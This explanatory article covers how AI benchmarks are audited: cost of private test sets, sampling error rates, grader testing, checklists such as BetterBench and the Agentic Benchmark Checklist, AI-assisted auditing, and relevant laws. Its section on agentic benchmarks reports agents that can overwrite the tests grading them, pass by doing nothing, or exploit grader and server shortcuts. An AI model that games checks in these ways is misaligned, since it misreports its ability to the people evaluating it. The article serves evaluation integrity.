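At $500 per question, near the middle of the range that Epoch AI advertised for FrontierMath, 100 private questions cost $50,000, not counting the cost of checking them. That many questions can expose a badly inflated score. If a model gets 95% on a large public test and 80% on 100 equally difficult private questions, the gap is almost four standard errors. An evaluator would need about 1,400 questions, or $700,000, for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. Replacing a tenth of those questions each month would cost another $840,000 a year.

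A small private test set is a sensible check on a public benchmark, but ranking closely matched models on private questions is expensive. To compare public and private scores fairly, the builders should write one pool of questions and choose the private ones at random.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty test items. If the 1,134 private tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro were as faulty as OpenAI's agents judged the public ones to be, about 310 would be broken, and only Scale AI could find out. The owner of a private test should therefore let independent specialists check the items under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the items after retiring them. Builders can avoid the expense of secrecy when they use unsolved problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as those in FrontierMath Erdős.

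## How can a benchmark be audited, and does any law require it?

An audit is a systematic check of a benchmark's items, grading and documentation. Both public and private benchmarks can be audited if the auditor can see the items and the records of past runs. No law appears to require audits of the public benchmarks that developers quote, so they happen only when a developer, a benchmark's maker or an outside researcher decides to do one.

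### An audit from start to finish

A full audit has seven steps:

1. Trace where the items came from, who checked them and what their licences allow.
2. Draw a random sample of items.
3. Have specialists solve the sample without seeing the answer key.
4. Run answers of known quality through the grader.
5. Look for leaked items.
6. Recalculate the published scores without the faults.
7. Publish a dated record of every change.

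The origin of an item matters because builders often copy from older benchmarks. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks and traced some to errors that the builders had copied unchanged from source datasets. An auditor who finds such an error should check every other benchmark that used the same source. The licence determines whether the auditor may publish corrected items.

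The size of the sample determines how precise the result is. Suppose an auditor checks 100 random items and finds errors in 10. The best estimate of the error rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 18%. In a benchmark of 2,500 items, that means anywhere from about 120 to 440 faulty ones. Larger samples narrow the interval slowly:

| Items checked | Errors found | 95% interval for the error rate |
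|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 3% to 22% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% to 18% |
| 200 | 20 | 6% to 15% |
| 400 | 40 | 7% to 13% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 8% to 12% |

Even if the auditor finds no errors in 100 items, the true rate could be almost 4%.

Auditors often look mainly at the items that leading models fail, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, because faults are more common there. This finds more faults per hour but doesn't give the benchmark's overall error rate. An auditor can still focus on the failed items and estimate the overall rate by sampling both groups, then weighting each group's fault rate by its share of the benchmark. If leading models fail 20% of the items, and the samples show faults in half of those and in 3% of the rest, the overall rate is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 3% = 12.4%.

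Specialists who check a benchmark item shouldn't see its official answer, because people who know the answer tend to find reasons to support it. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) took this precaution when it used AI models to audit the 1,047 test items of MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark of medical calculations. One model reviewed each official answer and how the builders had derived it. A separate agent then recalculated the answer from the patient's notes and the question alone.

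When a specialist disagrees with a benchmark's answer key, either one may be wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 answers in the key are wrong and the specialist makes a mistake on one item in ten. The specialist will disagree with about 5 wrong answers and with 9 or 10 correct ones, so about two-thirds of the disagreements are the specialist's own errors. Somebody else has to compare both solutions and decide which is right.

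The grading software can also cause disagreements. For *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, one author checked 420 items without seeing the automated labels. The author disagreed with 42 of the labels, and in 40 of those cases the software had misread the model's reply.

### Testing the grader

An auditor can test a grader with answers whose quality is already known. The grader should accept the official solution and a correct solution written differently. It should reject an empty reply, a reply that lists every possible answer, and code that tampers with the tests.

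The results can also help to correct a score. If the grader accepts a share a of correct work and a share b of incorrect work, a model with a true success rate of p gets a measured score of

s = ap + b(1 − p), so p = (s − b)/(a − b).

If a grader accepts 90% of correct work and 5% of incorrect work, a measured score of 73% corresponds to a true rate of (0.73 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or 80%. This correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes equally often with every model. That's doubtful for coding tests, where a strict grader is more likely to accept correct code from a model that happens to write like the original programmer.

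Some grading errors leave no visible sign. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) audited two carefully maintained agent leaderboards, HAL and tau2-bench, using only their published files. On one set of airline customer-service tasks, a general-purpose agent scored 13 points below an agent built for that benchmark. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't start the grader. The leaderboard recorded its ungraded attempts, about half the total, as failures. When Liu graded them by the benchmark's own rule, the gap disappeared.

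The audit also found a cost column that counted some model calls twice, and records that listed the grader's actions as the agent's. HAL's maintainers confirmed their three errors within five weeks. Liu recommends that leaderboards report the share of attempts they graded, count each model call's cost once, and label who performed each recorded action.

### Correcting the scores and recording the changes

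Checking whether test items leaked into the training data is the hardest step for an outsider. Without access to the developer's training data, the auditor can detect leaks only from the model's output, for example if it recites a solution or does much worse on reworded items.

The auditor then recalculates the scores on the sound items. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 items are broken, and two models are tied at 80%:

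| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 items | 400 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| The 50 broken items | 5 (10%) | 25 (50%) |
| The 450 sound items | 395 (87.8%) | 375 (83.3%) |

Model A is ahead on the sound items. Model B's 25 passes on broken items may come from lucky guesses, weak tests or memorised solutions. An auditor checking for leaks should inspect those passes first.

Every correction needs a date and a version number, because a new grader produces new scores even when nobody reruns a model. Liu found that one correct and publicly announced fix reordered a leaderboard. In another case, a check in the newer grading software misread four files and cut their scores by 59 to 82 points without an error message. Leaderboards should state their grader's version and publish the old and new results side by side when they change it.

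### BetterBench and its 46 criteria

Auditors can also examine how well a benchmark was designed, documented and maintained. For *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users, drew up 46 criteria and applied them to 24 benchmarks, 16 of them for foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as language models). A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for only mentioning it and 0 otherwise. At least two members of the team reviewed each benchmark and agreed on its score.

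| Stage | Examples of criteria | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Define the ability, involve specialists, give human results | 10.8 |
| Implementation | Supply working code and a script that reproduces the published results | 6.2 |
| Documentation | Explain how the data was collected, state limitations and the licence | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | Keep the code usable, name a contact, let users report faults | 9.6 |

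The most common failures concerned checking the results. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy-to-run script for reproducing their published results, and another four had only a partial one. For 14, the makers neither ran the same model several times nor reported any uncertainty.

MMLU got the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA got 11.0. Developers quoted both when they launched models without mentioning the difference in quality.

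Every criterion has the same weight, so a contact address counts as much as statistical significance. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark's makers could therefore raise its score by meeting the easy criteria, but argue that even this would improve the benchmark. More seriously, the assessment doesn't re-solve any items, so a well-documented benchmark with many wrong answers in its key could still score well. The score therefore can't replace the sampling described above.

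### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist found

Tests of agents need further checks, because an agent acts in a computing environment that can break or offer shortcuts. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first, task validity, means an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, means the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. The third covers how the benchmark's makers report results and known faults.

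Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. For some of the faults, the researchers measured the possible effect on scores:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent that does nothing passes the tasks meant to be impossible | A useless agent scores 38% |
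| SWE-Lancer | Agents can overwrite the tests that grade them | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Correctness about 31 points too high |
| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text and accepts some empty replies | Scores 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | 13 of 46 tasks broke when websites changed | Score of one agent 28 points too low |

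In τ-bench, for example, a customer may ask to change a ticket whose terms don't allow changes. The agent should refuse, so the grader checks that the booking stays the same. An agent that never replies also passes such tasks, and it passed enough of them to outscore an agent based on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%.

Not all the effects in the table are corrections to published scores. The 38% and 100% show what a useless or dishonest agent could get, and there is no evidence that a developer reported such a result. The KernelBench figure does concern published work, because it comes from rechecking programs that other researchers had reported as correct. The OSWorld figure equals the share of broken tasks (13 of 46), which implies that the agent deserved credit for every one of them, so it is the largest error those tasks could cause.

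The researchers also used the checklist to repair their own CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause if a guess is right and then measures the delay. The grader only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command somewhere in its request, even if the database never ran it. This fault inflated the results by 32.5 points. Another fault let agents reach a forbidden server by a shortcut, and closing the shortcut lowered success rates by 10%. Overall, the checklist reduced the overestimate by 33 points.

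### Datasheets, benchmark cards and canary strings

An audit goes faster if the makers have recorded what they did. They can use several formats for this, which do different jobs:

| Format | What it records | What it can help to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how people collected a dataset, its contents and its permitted uses | Loss of provenance, use of data for the wrong purpose |
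| Benchmark card | What a benchmark is meant to measure, its scoring method and limits | Claims that go beyond the test |
| Machine-readable metadata | Files, fields, licence and version in a form that software can read | Confusion between versions |
| Canary string | A unique code that marks a file as test data | Accidental training on the file |

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's builder puts into every test file so that developers can find those files in their training data and delete them. Builders can't force developers to search, and a search misses any question that somebody has copied to a forum without the code. The code can also be used to test a model after training, since a model that can recite it has probably trained on at least one marked page.

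Reuel and colleagues found that almost none of the 24 benchmarks they assessed included standard metadata, and that only a few used canary strings or encrypted their items. These figures are from 2024 and may be out of date. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has since begun to require machine-readable metadata for new datasets. But none of the four formats shows that an answer key is correct, since even an accurate datasheet may describe a careless review.

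### No leaderboard without an audit trail

In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed a rule for coding tests: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to publish the following with it:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and which items they removed
- which names, formats or other details the tests require without stating them
- what the makers did to limit leaks
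- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

A developer that quoted 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, for instance, would also have to report that an audit had found at least 82 of the 500 tasks faulty, and give the model's score on the rest. Readers could then see whether a model still leads when the faulty tasks are excluded.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a programming test called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for its previous model. It gave no results for competitors and didn't say what the test contained or who had checked it.

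The rule has drawbacks. Developers can train their models to meet any hidden requirements that are listed, so the benchmark's makers should add the missing details to the instructions, which every model receives. The owner of a private test can't publish its faulty items while the test is in use, but could let an independent auditor publish the number and type of faults.

Disclosure alone may also have little effect, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept reporting coding scores despite their footnotes about memorisation. A second score would be harder to overlook than a footnote, especially if the leaderboard ranked models by it.

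### Software and AI models as auditors

Automatic methods can search a whole benchmark for suspicious items, which people can rarely afford to do. One approach uses models' past answers. Item response theory, which test designers developed for exams, estimates the chance that a candidate answers an item correctly. A common version is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the candidate's ability, b the item's difficulty and a how well the item separates strong candidates from weak ones. On a sound item, stronger models do better and a is positive. If a is negative, stronger models do worse, and a likely reason is that the key is wrong.

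Land built an indicator on this theory using the answers of 114 models. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the others. At these rates, if the indicator flagged 500 items in a benchmark of 10,000, about 405 of them would be faulty, but so would about 285 of the 9,500 it didn't flag.

Programs can also look for requirements that the instructions leave out. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, compared the names and file paths that coding tests require with those in the instructions. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of 98 graded milestones in software projects, 25 had a test that depended on a name or path that a model could neither read nor infer. Models failed these milestones in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar milestones without such a test. The method missed about one fault in 14, and about one in nine of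 its warnings was wrong.

*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchGuard, which has a language model read a task's instructions, official solution, grading program and computing environment together and look for contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's authors confirmed. One task's instructions specified a heart recording in one file, but the official solution used a different file. Another task's instructions required the chemical codes of drugs, but the grader checked for their names. Several rounds of human review had missed both of these faults.

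Specialists had also reviewed 50 biology tasks and revised 17 of them, correcting 24 problems. Five models together found 20 of the 24. Checking all 50 tasks cost less than $15. Four of the six authors work at Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, although the specialists made their revisions independently of BenchGuard. The study doesn't establish how many of BenchGuard's other warnings were false alarms. BenchGuard's confidence ratings also aren't reliable probabilities, so Tu and colleagues leave the final decision to experts.

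Different models can give very different error counts. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) checked test items from HH-RLHF, a collection of people's choices between two chatbot answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. Some of these disagreements may be about taste, since people can reasonably prefer different answers.

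Changing the answer key whenever a particular model's answer differs from it also risks making the audit circular, because models that give similar answers will score higher on the corrected test. AI auditors are therefore best suited to finding contradictions that a person can confirm, such as a wrong file name. For disputed medical or moral judgements, the auditor needs qualified people who haven't seen the model's answer.

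### Who pays for an audit

Human review remains the main expense. At $100 an hour, the 404 hours that engineers spent checking SWE-Bench Pro for its second version would cost about $40,000. A large developer can easily afford this, but a university group may have no money left for its benchmark after publishing the paper.

AI developers have paid for several of the best-known audits, but they can choose which benchmarks to examine. A company that audits only the tests on which it is losing will mostly expose faults that lower its own score, even if every fault is real. Benchmark makers have a reason to avoid finding faults, because an audit may discredit their work. Scale AI nevertheless reported more faulty tasks in its own benchmark than OpenAI had.

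Public funders or a common fund could pay for audits on a fixed schedule, starting with the most widely quoted benchmarks, so that the payer has less influence over which ones are audited. Publishing the verdict on every item would help no matter who pays, because outsiders could check a sample of the auditor's decisions. Liu's audit shows that a single researcher can find serious errors cheaply when leaderboards publish their files.

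### When to repair a benchmark and when to retire it

A faulty benchmark can still show which models are better while its makers repair it, as long as removing the faulty items doesn't change the ranking. When Ding removed the affected tests from SWE-Milestone, the ranking stayed the same, although some scores within projects changed. If the order of the leading models does change, the leaderboard's operators should stop publishing the old ranking at once.

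Leaks are harder to fix than unclear instructions. A benchmark's maker can add a missing requirement, but can't remove a solution from models that have already learned it. Tests that rely on live websites also break as the sites change, even when nobody has made a mistake, as OSWorld's did. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the test environment when a benchmark is released.

Reuel and colleagues recommend version numbers for small corrections, a new benchmark version for large ones, and a clear notice on all official pages once the makers stop maintaining a benchmark. They didn't score how makers retire benchmarks, because all 24 benchmarks they assessed were still active.

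A notice can't stop others from quoting the scores. OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. By then, its results were common in sales presentations and companies' purchasing plans. The replacement OpenAI recommended, SWE-Bench Pro, had many faults too, so makers and developers should audit a replacement before they recommend it. Leaderboard operators should mark old scores as withdrawn instead of deleting them, so that readers can trace earlier claims.

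### What laws and official guidance require

Several laws require developers to test their models or submit to audits. That is different from a duty to check the test data:

| Rule | Testing models or auditing developers | Checking evaluation data |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers must evaluate their models | No explicit duty |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers must test their systems | Required for the provider's own test data |
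| EU code of practice, voluntary | Signatories evaluate their models, usually with outside evaluators as well | Indirect, through standards of validity |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | None reported |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large developers undergo annual independent audits from 2028 | None reported |

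The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, come closest to requiring an audit of evaluation data. Article 10 of the AI Act says that testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also manage how they collect and label the data, and examine it for bias. For some biometric systems, an approved outside body can inspect the data. But these duties cover the data a company uses to test its own product, and publishing a benchmark for others doesn't by itself make a university or company subject to them. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

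The Act calls for developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, but it doesn't require anyone to verify the answer keys in those tools. Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means, roughly, that a result doesn't come from a flaw in the test. A developer that relied on a benchmark with many known errors would struggle to meet that standard, so signatories have a reason to check the items in the benchmarks they use.

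Official guidance is more specific about test data, but nobody has to follow it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to inspect items by hand where possible, document how accurately a benchmark's description matches its content, and consider the risk of contamination. In the United States, NIST published a draft of its practices for benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and described them as voluntary. In November it opened another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment. NIST has also started a programme that tests models on data it keeps from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Withholding the data protects NIST's own tests from leaks, but other benchmark makers don't have to do the same.

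Illinois has gone furthest of the three American states. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. These audits may still not examine the benchmarks themselves, since an auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it had promised without checking whether the tests' official answers were right.

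General laws against deceptive advertising may apply when a developer publishes a score it knows to be false. They let authorities act against the claim after it is published, but they don't require anyone to check the benchmark's items beforehand.
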